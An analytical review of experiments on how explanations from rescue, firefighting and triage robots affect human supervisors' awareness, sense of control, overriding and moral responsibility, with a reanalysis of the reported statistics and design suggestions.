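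The selection also depends on moral principles, as Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*. Their system checks a robot's plan against a chosen principle and explains why it is permissible or not. Their example is a train that will kill five people, or one if someone pulls a lever.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Do nothing |
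|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism: reach the best possible final state | Permissible | Not permissible |
| Do no harm: cause no bad outcome | Not permissible | Permissible |
| Deontology: take no action that is bad in itself | Permissible | Permissible |

Under utilitarianism, the explanation compares all the deaths in both final states. Under the do-no-harm principle, it leaves out the five deaths from doing nothing, because the robot's actions did not cause them. Under deontology, it mentions no consequences at all, and both options are permissible only because the model does not class pulling the lever as bad in itself. In a user study, Krarup and colleagues found that such explanations helped people recognise which principle a robot was following.

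Under the do-no-harm definition, a rescue robot that goes to A does not cause B's death, because B was already injured and the robot did nothing to B. A list of the harms the robot causes would leave B out, so a leader who relied on the list could approve the trip to A without learning that B might die.

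## The rescue experiment on consequential and counterfactual explanations

Zhang's master's thesis, the source of the collapsed-building example, also compared the four types of explanation. Zhang reasoned that a leader who sets priorities in advance finds it hard to foresee what the robot will do, because the results appear only later. Zhang expected explanations to improve that foresight, and better foresight to make the leader feel more in control. To test this, Zhang asked a firefighter which wording worked best, then tried that wording on 34 people.

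### The firefighter's ranking

The expert was a part-time firefighter in the Netherlands with years of experience in urban search and rescue. He took the role of team leader, looked at two example victims, and ranked five wordings on seven questions.

| Wording | Content | Ranked first for |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential | Between A and B, the robot will rescue A. | Being easiest to understand; matching his expectations |
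| Counterfactual | With younger age ranked above gender, it would have rescued B. | Nothing |
| Consequential and contrastive | It will rescue A, because distance comes first and A is closer than B. | Showing the robot's understanding of his values |
| Consequential and feature attribution | It will rescue A. On distance, the most important value, A scores "short". | Nothing |
| Consequential and counterfactual | It will rescue A. With younger age ranked above gender, it would have rescued B. | New information; reasons for the decision; predicting the robot; feeling in control |

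The combination ranked first on four questions, but last for ease of understanding and third for matching expectations. The forecast alone ranked first on those last two questions, and Zhang suggests this is because it is simple.

The ranking is weak evidence about the explanation types themselves because it comes from one person, contrast and attribution never appeared without a forecast, and their wordings were nearly the same. Distance was the top priority in both wordings. The only difference was that A's distance was described as short in the attribution, and A was described as closer than B in the contrastive explanation.

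The counterfactual was also false if all five wordings describe the same decision. According to the contrastive wording, distance is the leader's first priority and A is closer. Under its rule, the robot would therefore choose A before considering age or gender, and swapping the order of those two would not change its choice. The firefighter ranked the combination containing this counterfactual first for giving reasons and for helping him predict the robot. He had no particular reason to check the examples against the rule, but his ranking shows that an explanation can seem informative without being correct. The counterfactual in the later experiment avoided this mistake by swapping the characteristic that had decided the choice with another one.

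His practical advice was more useful. He pointed out that a nearby victim may still be behind many obstacles, so Zhang replaced distance with how hard the victim is to reach. He also thought a leader needs explanations more during a task than after it.

### How the user study worked

Zhang recruited the 34 participants on the Delft campus and through personal contacts, and 25 of them were aged 18 to 24. Each participant ranked five characteristics of victims: gender, age, level of injury, difficulty to reach and difficulty to rescue. They also chose a direction for each characteristic, such as whether younger or older victims should come first. They then watched the robot carry out three rounds of three rescues.

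Half the participants saw no explanation. The other half saw a two-part text that changed as new victims appeared. It contained a forecast of whom the robot would rescue, with the characteristic that had decided this, and a counterfactual describing whom it would have rescued if the participant had swapped two priorities.

After each round, Zhang interrupted the task to measure one level of situation awareness, with eight questions on perception, two on comprehension and six on projection. In an earlier pilot with four people, everyone got full marks for perception, and the questions did not distinguish people who had explanations from those who did not. Zhang therefore made the robot faster, added victims and hid their details until the participant moved the pointer over them. Zhang also made the questions harder, and three of the six projection questions were new what-if questions about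 a victim's characteristics.

The three victims in the projection questions show what these what-ifs demanded.

| Victim | Difficulty to reach | Level of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Robbie, a man of 82 | Middle | Middle |
| Lena, a woman of 69 | High | Middle |
| Simone, a woman of 66 | High | Low |

Suppose a participant prefers victims who are easy to reach, then those who are badly hurt, then women. The robot will rescue Robbie, Lena and Simone, in that order. One question was what the robot would do if Simone's injury were high rather than low. She would move ahead of Lena but stay behind Robbie, because he is easier to reach. The participant might have read on the screen that the robot would rescue Robbie because of the difficulty to reach, and that it would have rescued Lena if difficulty to reach and gender had swapped places in the ranking. That explanation does not answer the question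 about Simone, but it demonstrates the same kind of reasoning.

### Did the text improve awareness?

| Measure | No explanation | Forecast and counterfactual | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (0 to 100) | 26.47 | 40.20 | .036 |
| Average awareness (0 to 100) | 30.39 | 41.01 | .029 |
| Felt control (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 3.10 | .869 |

The projection scores correspond to 27 correct answers out of 102 for people without explanations and 41 out of 102 for people with them, or 1.6 and 2.4 out of six per person. Someone who guessed would get about 1.5 right, since four of the questions had three options, one had six, and one asked for a number of seconds. So people without explanations did hardly better than chance at predicting the robot's behaviour, although they had set its priorities themselves. People with explanations did better but still got most answers wrong.

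Even this gain may not mean that participants understood the rule better. Two of the six questions asked whom the robot would rescue next and why, which the forecast had stated. Participants had ten extra seconds to look at the screen before the projection questions, so they could have answered both from memory without understanding how the robot chose. Each group gave 34 answers to these two questions, enough to account for all 14 extra correct answers.

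The what-if questions are a better test, because the text never gave their answers. But only the people who read counterfactuals had any practice with questions of that form. The thesis reports only the total for all six questions, but Zhang has published the individual answers in *Collected data for thesis "Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control"* (2022), so other researchers could check which questions the gain came from.

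Zhang reports no significant gain in comprehension, but the two comprehension questions were only about how many seconds the robot took to reach a victim and to rescue that victim, and the text contained no times. A question about why the robot would choose a certain victim fits comprehension much better, but it was placed among the perception questions in the first round.

The rise in average awareness is also less clear than its p-value suggests. Projection contributed about 4.6 of the 10.6 points. The rest came from perception and comprehension, which the text did little to help directly, so the people in that group may have been somewhat more attentive. Zhang tested four awareness scores, and neither significant result would remain significant after a standard correction for four tests, which lowers the threshold from .05 to .0125.

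### What the comparison cannot separate

The experiment compared giving participants two sentences, a forecast and a counterfactual, with giving them neither, so it cannot show which sentence helped. The forecast also named the deciding characteristic, which is the simplest kind of feature attribution, and compared one victim with another, which is close to a contrastive explanation. Together, the two sentences therefore contained parts of all four types of explanation. Neither sentence predicted an outcome, such as how long the other victims would have to wait, so the experiment provides no evidence about that kind of consequential explanation.

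The counterfactual may have contributed nothing. When Love and colleagues tested a robot in a university entrance hall, people who read a reason and a counterfactual predicted its behaviour no better than people who read neither. An experiment to test this would need at least four groups: one given no text, one only the forecast, one only the counterfactual, and one both. The forecast should also leave out its reason. If the effects were as large as the projection gain Zhang found, about 25 people per group would give a good chance of detecting them. If the explanation types differed by half as much, each group would need about 100.

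Better awareness also could not improve the rescue itself, because the robot did the same thing whatever the participants understood. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* describes an experiment in which people worked with the machine, and the effect of explanations on performance depended on skill. Explanations helped novices, although the more involved ones could overload them. Experts performed worse with explanations, apparently because the distraction of reading them outweighed the benefit. Zhang's participants were not selected for rescue experience, so a gain in their awareness would not necessarily carry over to experienced team leaders.

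### Which sentence people preferred

After the task, the 17 people who had seen the text compared its two sentences on four questions.

| Which sentence is better for this? | Forecast | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Being understood | 9 (52.9%) | 8 (47.1%) |
| Understanding causality | 3 (17.6%) | 14 (82.4%) |
| Showing the robot's understanding of my values | 6 (35.3%) | 11 (64.7%) |
| Predicting what the robot will do next | 8 (47.1%) | 9 (52.9%) |

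Zhang found no significant difference between the sentences in a paired test (p = .270), but concluded from the percentages that counterfactual explanations were better overall. The test seems to have compared each person's total over the four questions. A total would hide a preference limited to one question, because answers to two of the questions were split almost evenly.

Testing each question separately gives a slightly different result. If people chose at random, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3 would occur with a probability of about .013, according to a sign test. Correcting for four questions raises this p-value to about .05. The 11 to 6 split on values has an uncorrected p-value of .33. These calculations are not in the thesis. So there is some evidence that people found the counterfactual better for understanding causality, but no good evidence of a preference on anything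 else.

That preference is a little surprising, since only the forecast contained the word "because". Participants may have preferred the counterfactual because it showed that their own ranking had made the difference, while the forecast named the deciding characteristic without explaining why that characteristic came first. The ranking is the more relevant cause for a leader who wants to know what their settings do.

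The near tie on prediction is harder to understand. Only the forecast said whom the robot would rescue next, so it should have come out well ahead if people took the question literally. They may have been thinking of later rescues too, or may not have remembered the sentences well. Some had skipped the counterfactual during the task for lack of time, and the questionnaire showed both sentences as templates, with placeholders instead of real victims and characteristics. Zhang believes that seeing the complete wording helped people recall the task. Even so, their answers reflect what they thought when they had time to read, and Trapp and colleagues found that people under time pressure tended to favour plain causal explanations.

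Thirteen of the 17 participants agreed that the explanations would help them the next time they set priorities, and one disagreed. Counterfactuals about priorities seem best suited to this purpose, but the experiment did not test whether the explanations helped in this way, because participants set their priorities once and could not revise them.

### Why felt control did not rise

Zhang had predicted that people with explanations would feel more in control, and they did not. The thesis offers several reasons:

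- The faster task left too little time to read. Four people mentioned missing information, and one complained that the text was too far from the robot on the screen.
- Participants could not override the robot or change their priorities once it had started. Six said they felt a lack of participation, and one reported that "all I could do was to observe the robot's actions".
- People differ in how well they handle several tasks at once. Five said the different tasks distracted them, while two found it easy to keep an overview.
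- Felt control may depend more on whether people think that setting priorities matters and can see the robot following them. One participant without explanations felt in control for exactly this reason.

The last point differs from the finding in the triage study by van der Waa and colleagues, where none of the experts felt that setting values beforehand gave them control.

Frequent gamers felt more in control than the others (3.44 against 2.96 out of 5). Zhang suggests that they may be more used to cooperating or better at processing information under pressure. However, in a regression that also included awareness, only the projection score predicted how in control participants felt.

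The experiment was also too small to detect the effect that regression implies. Scoring ten points higher on projection was associated with 0.17 points more felt control. Even if better projection caused the increase, the 13.7 points gained by the group with explanations would have raised felt control by only about 0.23 points. With 17 people per group, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.45 to a rise of about 0.4. The result makes a large effect unlikely, but it does not rule out the small one that Zhang's theory would predict.

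The experiment measured felt control broadly, as the average rating of five statements about keeping an overview, feeling responsible for the victims, being comfortable with the decisions, agreeing with the robot's choices, and feeling control over the system. Only the last is directly about control. An explanation might make someone more aware of a victim left behind, so that they feel more responsible but less comfortable. If these changes cancelled out, the average would stay the same.

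### Evidence from other experiments

In other studies, information about a machine's intentions has increased people's sense of control. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, showed people supervising a simulated aircraft system messages about what it would do next. The messages improved performance and acceptance of the system, and *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on the sense of control, reports that they also increased supervisors' sense of control. *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* likewise found that extra information about a system's decision was associated with a stronger sense of control. These results suggest that explanations can affect the sense of control. The text in the rescue experiment may have been too long for the time available,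 or its effect may have been too small to detect with 34 participants.

Another possibility is that people feel in control of a robot mainly when they set its priorities, which everyone in both of Zhang's groups had already done. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed 21 people about household robots and found that giving users control over the programming increased their sense of control. Having a third party program or operate the robot reduced it more than the robot's autonomy did. If this also holds in a rescue, a leader may feel less in control of a robot whose priorities came from headquarters, and explanations might then make more of a difference.

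Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, found that the specificity of an instruction also matters. Fifty people played a simple game in which they pressed a key, the computer announced "left" or "right", and a character moved that way to win or lose points. In some trials the player chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

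The researchers measured the sense of control in two ways. They asked players how much they had caused the movement, and they asked them to estimate short time intervals, because people tend to perceive the gap between their own action and its effect as shorter than it is. Whether or not they had chosen the direction, players underestimated the gap between pressing the key and hearing the computer's announcement, but not the gap between the announcement and the movement. When asked, however, they mostly judged that they had caused the movement if they had chosen its direction, and that they had not if the computer had chosen it. Players who won points by a random move also gave low ratings, so the outcome does not explain this difference.

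A priority ranking falls somewhere between the arrow key and the space bar. It determines which victim the robot chooses, but the leader does not name the victim and may not know in advance who it will be. An explanation that connects the choice to the ranking could help the leader recognise the choice as a result of their own instruction. Didion and colleagues recommend designs that prompt people to reflect on their actions and responsibility, because the immediate feeling of control does not extend to the final outcome. Zhang's participants had little time for such reflection, the game's delays were under a second, and its stakes were only points, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to a rescue.

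People can also feel more in control than they are. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes experiments in which a computer improved people's performance by ignoring some of their commands. They felt more in control, although they had less influence over what happened. In the rescue simulation, participants had no influence once the robot had set off, so a text that made them feel more in control at that stage would have misled them. A better test would let people change their priorities between rounds and measure whether those who had read the text made changes that had the effects they intended.

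## The firefighting experiment on feature contributions and potential consequences

Verhagen and colleagues let supervisors override their simulated firefighting robots at any time, whereas participants in Zhang's rescue experiment could not intervene after the robot had set off. The firefighting experiment therefore shows what people do after reading an explanation as well as what they think of it.

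Each of the 72 participants supervised two robots, one more autonomous than the other. For each decision, the robot described the situation, the two options, who would decide and the predicted moral sensitivity score. A third of the participants saw only this information. Another third also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the score, and the rest also saw a list of each option's possible good and bad consequences.

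The group with the lists took decisions away from the robots more often than the other two groups did. The researchers concluded that people take on more moral responsibility when a robot explains potential consequences. Their experiment moderately supports the finding about overriding but gives much less support to the conclusion about responsibility.

### The task and the score

The robots searched for victims in burning buildings with 14 offices. Each building would collapse after 150 simulated minutes, or 15 minutes of real time. Four kinds of decision came up during the search.

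| Decision | When it came up |
|---|---|
| Keep searching for victims, or switch to fighting the fire | Four times, 20 simulated minutes apart |
| Put out the fire first, or evacuate the victim first | When the robot found a mildly injured victim in a burning office |
| Send in firefighters to find the source of the fire, or not | Once, after 30 simulated minutes |
| Send in firefighters to rescue a victim, or not | When the robot found a critically injured victim |

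The score determined whether the robot kept a decision or passed it to the supervisor, who could then reallocate it.

The survey behind the score described each kind of decision in two versions, so its 54 respondents can have given at most 432 direct ratings. At least 721 of the 1,153 data points must have come from the changes that respondents said would alter their ratings. The formulas therefore depend heavily on how people imagined they would judge altered situations. The researchers wanted a reasonable score that a robot could easily explain, and did not present the formulas as an accurate model of moral judgement, so this dependence is less of a problem.

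The researchers also used this survey to set the thresholds. Respondents rated how comfortable they would be with a robot making each decision, on a scale from −3 to +3, and in a regression, comfort turned into discomfort at a score of 4.2. The two thresholds, 3.5 and 5.0, lie on either side of this point. In the experiment, the less autonomous robot passed 71% of its decisions to the human supervisor, and the more autonomous one passed 19%.

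Suppose a robot finds one mildly injured victim in a burning office, the smoke is spreading fast and nobody has found the source of the fire. The formula for this kind of decision gives a score of 2.20 + 0.31 + 1.73 = 4.24. At that score, the less autonomous robot leaves the decision to the supervisor, while the more autonomous one decides by itself, although the average respondent would have been slightly uncomfortable with it doing so. If someone had already found the source, the score would be 2.51 and both robots would decide by themselves.

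### What the two explanations were about

A program used the formulas to calculate the feature contributions as Shapley values. In the example, the chart would show that the unknown source and the fast smoke make the decision more sensitive.

The researchers made their handwritten lists of consequences look as much like the charts as they could. For the same example, a list could give the risks of falling iron and a spreading fire.

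The chart is about who should make the decision, so a supervisor learns little from it about whether to evacuate or extinguish. Its features were also already on the screen. The list is about the decision itself, and someone new to firefighting learns from it about dangers they may not have thought of.

This makes it hard to say why the groups behaved differently. Consequences may be a better kind of explanation for a supervisor, but the list may also have worked because it was about the decision at hand, or because it mentioned alarming things such as falling iron. Telling every participant about these dangers in the tutorial would have helped separate the last possibility from the others.

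The handwritten lists also benefited from the researchers' knowledge of what could happen in the simulation, which they had built. A robot in a real fire would have to predict the consequences, and some of its predictions would be wrong. The experiment therefore provides evidence about good decision support written by people, but little evidence about whether robots can produce it.

### What the supervisors did

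The researchers compared the groups and the robots on five main measures.

| Measure | Type of explanation | More autonomous robot, compared with the less autonomous one |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's capacity | No significant effect (F = 1.39, p = .25) | No significant difference (F = 0.89, p = .34) |
| Trust in its morality | No significant effect (F = 1.36, p = .26) | Lower (F = 9.32, p < .005) |
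| Stated agreement with who decided | No significant effect (F = 0.23) | Lower (F = 7.64, p < .01) |
| Share of allocations not overridden | Lowest with consequences (F = 3.81, p < .05) | Lower (F = 28.63, p < .0001) |
| Meaningful human control | No significant effect (F = 1.76, p = .17) | Lower (F = 4.98, p < .05) |

Participants who saw potential consequences accepted fewer of the robots' allocations than those who saw feature contributions (F = 6.07) or no extra information (F = 5.88). Showing feature contributions made hardly any difference compared with showing no extra information.

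Before the experiment, the researchers registered predictions that consequences would lower trust in the more autonomous robot and raise meaningful human control over both robots, but the results confirmed neither. When asked directly, the group with consequences agreed with the robots' allocations about as much as the other groups did. A person can agree with most allocations and still want to make a few of the robot's decisions personally. Overriding an allocation is therefore not the same as disagreeing with it, although the paper uses the share of allocations left alone as its objective measure of agreement.

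The robot's autonomy had clearer effects than its explanations did. People trusted the less autonomous robot more on moral matters, overrode it less, and had slightly more control over it by the researchers' measure (51% versus 47%). But only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the robots. Of those who did, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one, and five had no preference.

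### How strong the evidence on overriding is

To find out which kind of override had increased, the researchers classified each decision as left alone, taken over by the supervisor or handed to the robot. They used a chi-square test to compare the counts with those expected if the explanation made no difference, and found a highly significant difference (χ² = 27.90, p < .0001). The largest reported deviation was among people who saw consequences, who took over more decisions than expected (residual 3.85, where values beyond about ±2 are unusual). People with no extra information took over fewer (−2.26).

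The association is small, with a Cramér's V of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may understate the practical effect, because it covers all decisions and supervisors probably left most of them alone. The reported statistics imply about 1,890 decisions. Assuming for illustration that supervisors took over a tenth of them, the residuals would correspond to takeover rates of about 15% when supervisors saw potential consequences and 7% when they saw no extra information, a difference that would matter to a fire brigade.

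The p-value, by contrast, makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The test treats the 1,890 decisions as independent, but they came from 72 people, who made or supervised about 26 each. Someone who likes to be in charge will take over many decisions regardless of the explanation. If decisions by the same person had a correlation of only 0.1, the test statistic would fall from 27.9 to about 8 and no longer be significant.

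The comparison that gave F = 3.81 does not have this flaw, because it uses each person's own rate of overriding. It is better evidence but much less decisive. Its p-value works out at about .02, which would not be significant after a strict correction for the five measures in the table. But the researchers had predicted that consequences would lower agreement with the more autonomous robot, so they did not come across this result by chance among many comparisons. It is more likely than not that the lists led people to take over more decisions, but a second experiment could easily find a smaller effect or none.

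Giving people more explanation does not always make them override the robot more often. In Wu's experiment with a version of the same simulation, people who saw both a chart and changed values overrode the robot less often than people who saw only the chart, but the difference was not significant.

### The rise at higher scores

Verhagen and colleagues also report that the effect grew with a decision's moral sensitivity. They used the sensitivity score to group the decisions that the robots had kept for themselves, and plotted how many the supervisors took over. With the more autonomous robot, takeovers by supervisors who were shown potential consequences rose once the score passed 4.1, while takeovers by the other two groups of supervisors stayed flat. With the less autonomous robot, the differences were modest throughout.

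The researchers did not test statistically whether people responded to the lists mainly when a lot was at stake. Such a trend would be good evidence that the lists made people think about the moral side of the decision. The points in the plot represent 25 decisions on average and sometimes only 12, so a single takeover can move a point by four to eight percentage points. Their one related test, of whether the effect of explanations on overriding differed between the two robots, found no significant difference (p = .22).

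The rise also has another possible explanation, which follows from the formula for choosing between searching and firefighting:

M = 0.37 + 3.74 (number of victims unknown) or 4.63 (one victim) or 4.65 (several victims) + 0.002R + 0.39 (fire source unknown)

R is again the number of minutes until the building may collapse. Unless the building is known to be empty, the score is at least 0.37 + 3.74 = 4.11, so decisions of this kind first appear in the plot at almost exactly the score where takeovers began to rise.

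In the building with an unknown number of victims, the formula gives scores between 4.11 and 4.80, so the more autonomous robot kept these decisions and the less autonomous one passed them on. In the other building, which had several known victims, the score is at least 5.02 and both robots passed the decision on. Only the more autonomous robot ever chose the overall tactic itself, and only at scores above 4.1.

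Perhaps people who saw consequences wanted to choose the tactic themselves and cared less about the score. That would explain both the rise with one robot and the modest differences with the other. This explanation may be wrong, because the plot includes other decisions with high scores, such as the example with the fast smoke. The researchers could check it by comparing takeovers within each kind of decision.

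### Whether people overrode the right decisions

The researchers also measured how often people intervened correctly, because a supervisor who takes over every decision does not necessarily supervise well. They used a threshold of 4.2, the score at which survey respondents became uncomfortable.

With the more autonomous robot, a supervisor should take over decisions that score from 4.2 to 5.0, leave those below 4.2 to the robot, and not hand back those above 5.0. The less autonomous robot already hands the supervisor every decision that scores above 3.5, so any override of it counts as a mistake.

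By this standard, most of the extra takeovers at scores above 4.1 with the more autonomous robot were correct. But people who saw consequences also took over more decisions at most of the lower scores, and they took over more from the less autonomous robot, where the measure counts every takeover as unnecessary. The paper does not report the rate of correct behaviour for each type of explanation, so it does not show whether the correct takeovers outweighed the unnecessary ones. Across all groups, supervisors of the more autonomous robot took over only 27% of the decisions they should have.

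There is some indirect evidence in the measure of meaningful human control. It has five parts, each scored from 0 to 1:

- how much control the supervisor felt during the task
- how well they knew the situation
- how well they understood the robot
- how often they intervened correctly
- how well they understood their moral responsibility

The final score is the lowest of the five, on the principle that control is only as strong as its weakest part. The following counts of how often each part was the lowest are converted from the researchers' percentages. Each group produced 48 scores, because each of its 24 people worked with two robots. Some totals are slightly higher than 48 because of ties.

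| Lowest part | No extra information | Feature contributions | Potential consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct intervention | 8 of 49 | 5 of 48 | 2 of 50 |
| Felt control | 8 of 49 | 8 of 48 | 12 of 50 |

Correct intervention was the weak point least often among people who saw consequences. This is consistent with the lists improving their interventions, but the numbers are tiny. A part can also stop being the lowest because another got worse, and felt control was the weak point more often in this group. The researchers think the extra decisions made the task more demanding.

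Taking the lowest part also makes the final score insensitive to explanations. If a supervisor scores 0.5 on understanding the robot, and a better explanation raises their score on correct intervention from 0.7 to 0.9, the final score is still 0.5. Understanding the robot was the lowest part in 39% of cases, so the lists could have improved people's interventions considerably without changing the overall result. The lack of a significant effect on meaningful human control is therefore weak evidence that explanations do not matter.

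Five experts had warned Verhagen about this in a focus group before the experiment. They wanted to see the separate scores because a single total loses information. Two of them also thought that needless interventions hardly matter for meaningful human control, while missed ones do. If those two are right, the researchers' measure makes the extra takeovers look worse than they are, as long as supervisors can cope with the additional work.

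These results don't show whether the supervisors made better decisions than the robots would have. The robots followed firefighting guidelines as far as possible. In the example with the fast smoke and the unknown fire source, the guidelines suggest evacuating first, and a supervisor who took over might well have made the same choice. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how many victims people rescued, but most participants rescued everyone, so there was little room for improvement.

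### From taking over to taking responsibility

Verhagen and colleagues suggest that consequences led to more takeovers because the lists reminded people of their duty to bring about good outcomes. The lists may also have let people foresee what might follow from an act, which philosophers consider a condition of moral responsibility. By this account, people who took over more decisions accepted more responsibility.

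The researchers support this with interviews in which they asked 22 participants why they had left decisions alone or taken them over. They sorted the reasons for taking over into three themes.

| Reason for taking over | No extra information | Feature contributions | Potential consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance and safety | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The robot's capability and alignment | 3 | 3 | 5 |
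| Human control and responsibility | 0 | 4 | 5 |

People who had seen consequences often mentioned responsibility, but those who had seen feature contributions mentioned it almost as often, and they did not override the robots noticeably more than people with no extra information. So thoughts of responsibility do not seem to explain why the group that saw consequences behaved differently. One person in that group explained a takeover by saying that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". This reason is based on the moral sensitivity score, which all three groups saw, rather than on any listed consequence.

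A more basic problem is that taking over a decision is not the same as accepting responsibility for it. One supervisor may take over out of curiosity, boredom or distrust. Another may read the list, conclude that the robot is well placed to decide, and knowingly answer for the result. The first would score as more responsible than the second on the researchers' measure. The researchers regard leaving a decision alone as a sign of passive compliance, but they cannot tell from the log of button presses whether a supervisor simply complied or considered the decision and agreed with it.

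After each task, participants rated from 1 to 7 how morally responsible they held themselves and, separately, the robot for bad outcomes such as the loss of victims. Comparing these ratings between explanations could have tested the conclusion, but the paper reports only that responsibility was the lowest part of the control score in 12% of cases. The researchers also averaged the two ratings into one score. Unless they reversed the robot rating, which the paper does not mention, someone who blamed the robot as much as themselves would count as understanding their own responsibility very well.

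In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a delivery drone through ten emergencies. Participants could choose from all six possible actions, or from four, two or one when an AI system blocked the rest as unsafe. The last emergency always ended in a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and there was no significant difference among those three groups. The people with one action also made the best decisions, because the system had left them only the right one. People can therefore perform well while feeling less responsible, which is a reason not to infer performance from a sense of responsibility, or the reverse.

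The drone study also suggests that felt responsibility depends more on having a real choice than on the number of options. In the firefighting experiment, all three groups had the same power to override the robots, so they may have felt about equally responsible, even if one group used that power more. But Faas and colleagues did not vary explanations, so a list of consequences might still make people feel more responsible.

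### The researchers' replies and later work

Verhagen and colleagues accept that their robots are simple and that their formulas apply only to firefighting, but point out that other researchers could build such formulas for other fields in the same way. They also accept that the cut-off of 4.2 is subjective, since nobody knows the true point at which a human should decide. They defend it on the grounds that it is based on people's judgements and affected only the measure of correct intervention. The results on overriding indeed do not depend on the cut-off, but any claim that people overrode the right decisions does.

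The participants came from the university and from personal contacts, and 68 of the 72 were between 18 and 34. The researchers defend this sample by saying that the groups had similar attitudes to risk, technology and utilitarian ethics, and that testing people in person kept them engaged. They also cite a finding that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. These are good reasons to take the comparison between the groups seriously, but they do not show that firefighters would react the same way.

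Verhagen's 2026 dissertation includes the experiment but is inconsistent about how much it proves. The summary says that the findings "suggest" that people take on greater moral responsibility, which is more cautious than the original paper. A later passage on the benefits to society goes further than the paper and calls explanations of potential consequences "required" for responsible teamwork. The experiment does not support that, because none of its measures clearly showed that people without such explanations failed to act responsibly.

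The dissertation also describes a physical robot whose design drew on the experiment. It searches smoke-filled rooms by proposing three destinations, explaining them and driving to the one the operator picks. Verhagen compared it with remote control in trials with four people, a video study with 26 others and an interview with an expert who had operated firefighting robots. These tests did not compare types of explanation. No replication of the original comparison seems to have appeared by December 2026.

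The dissertation recommends testing such systems with firefighters at the Rotterdam brigade's training sites. The choice of participants could matter a great deal for the lists of consequences. Students may have taken over decisions because they learned from the list that iron can fall from a burning roof. Experienced firefighters, who would actually use the list, already know this, so it might affect them very little.

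## Matching the explanation to the supervisor's task

How much an explanation helps depends on what the supervisor already knows, what they are doing and how long they have to read. A team leader who sets a robot's priorities before a mission can study several examples, but during the mission may have only seconds to decide whether to call the robot back from victim A. In their triage study, van der Waa and colleagues chose different explanations for different divisions of work.

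### Explanations in the triage study

Three hospital professionals and four volunteers with triage experience sent simulated patients to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. They handled 16 patients alone and then 16 with each of three agents, always in the same order. (One of them missed the second agent because of a technical fault.)

The first agent, which only gave advice, offered all three of the study's explanation types. Confidence explanations were meant to help people decide whether to trust the advice. Feature attributions could expose a bias, such as favouring patients of a certain marital status. Contrastive explanations compared the advised treatment with one other option, and could show people something they had overlooked when deciding against the advice.

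The second agent passed moral decisions to the person. It used contrastive explanations for this allocation, which has only two possible results, and feature attributions for its own treatment decisions, where the foil was less clear. The third agent made every decision itself and gave only feature attributions, because people can read them quickly.

The professionals hardly read any of the explanations. One said of the third agent, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Two left patients with the second agent without checking its reasons, because checking took too long. Those who asked for an explanation mostly did so when the agent's decision differed from their own. All seven found that they learned more about the third agent by watching it than by reading its explanations.

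Many participants changed their minds when the first agent disagreed with them. They thought its advice represented what doctors in general would do, and one ignored the explanations for that reason. But the researchers had derived the advice from the choices of ten non-experts. A sentence telling participants this might have helped more than any of the three explanations.

Afterwards, all seven professionals called the explanations useful. They may have said this out of politeness to the interviewer, but explanations that people cannot read during a task may also be valuable once it is over. When they moved on to the second agent, five of them missed having the first agent's estimates of a patient's chance of survival under each treatment. The researchers had not presented these estimates as an explanation, but the professionals regarded them as one.

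Van der Waa and colleagues attribute the professionals' weak sense of control over the third agent to the delay before they saw the effects of the values they had stated. But this agent was also the only one that people could not overrule, and six of the seven ranked it last for that reason. The lack of an override is therefore at least as likely a cause as the delay.

### What each task requires

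It can be hard for supervisors to foresee the effects of priorities they set beforehand, as the scoring rule in the triage study shows. The second and third agents gave a patient three points for severe symptoms, two for average ones and one for mild ones, then added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each priority the professional had stated about age, profession, gender and children. A patient with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care if there was a bed, and one with at least 1.5 went to the ward.

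Suppose someone gives priority to people under 60, medical staff, women and parents. A young nurse with children and average symptoms scores 2 + 1 = 3 and goes to intensive care. A severely ill man of 70 with no children and no medical job scores 3 − 1 = 2 and goes to the ward. Someone who answers the four questions one by one could easily miss this result.

A behaviour forecast for these two patients would reveal the problem before the work starts. A counterfactual about the settings would then show that removing any two of the four priorities fixes it, because both patients would score 2.5 and qualify for intensive care. The rescue experiment gives this combination modest support, since people who read a forecast and a counterfactual predicted the robot's behaviour somewhat better.

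A leader deciding whether to override needs a quick way to find a fault in the robot's choice. "A rather than B, because A is nearer" is enough for a leader who knows that rubble blocks the way to A to see the mistake. If the robot's facts are right, the leader still has to judge whether the result is acceptable, which requires knowing that B will wait twenty minutes. A message giving one reason and one outcome, both about the option the leader has in mind, is therefore better than a full chart. In the firefighting experiment, lists of consequences probably led to more overriding, while charts made hardly any difference. A counterfactual is worth the extra reading time only if the leader can make the change at once, for instance by ordering the robot to put out a fire.

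Once the supervisor has taken over the decision, the likely results of each option matter more than the robot's reasons for its own choice. The triage professionals wanted survival chances to help them decide. But forecasts for options that a robot usually avoids can be badly wrong, so the robot should also report how uncertain each forecast is.

**Reviewing afterwards.** After the mission, the reviewer has a record of what happened and time to read. Feature attributions for many decisions can show that a factor such as age keeps influencing the robot. The reviewer should look at the size of the bars and ignore their direction, because positive and negative contributions tend to cancel out. Counterfactuals about the settings then help the reviewer choose a correction, and a contrastive explanation helps the leader answer B's family. The reviewer can also compare the robot's forecasts with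 what happened.

### The four types side by side

No experiment seems to have compared how long all four types of explanation take to read, so the reading times below are rough estimates for short messages and small charts.

| | Feature attribution | Contrastive | Counterfactual | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which factors weighed, and how much? | Why this option rather than that one? | What would have changed the choice? | What will follow? |
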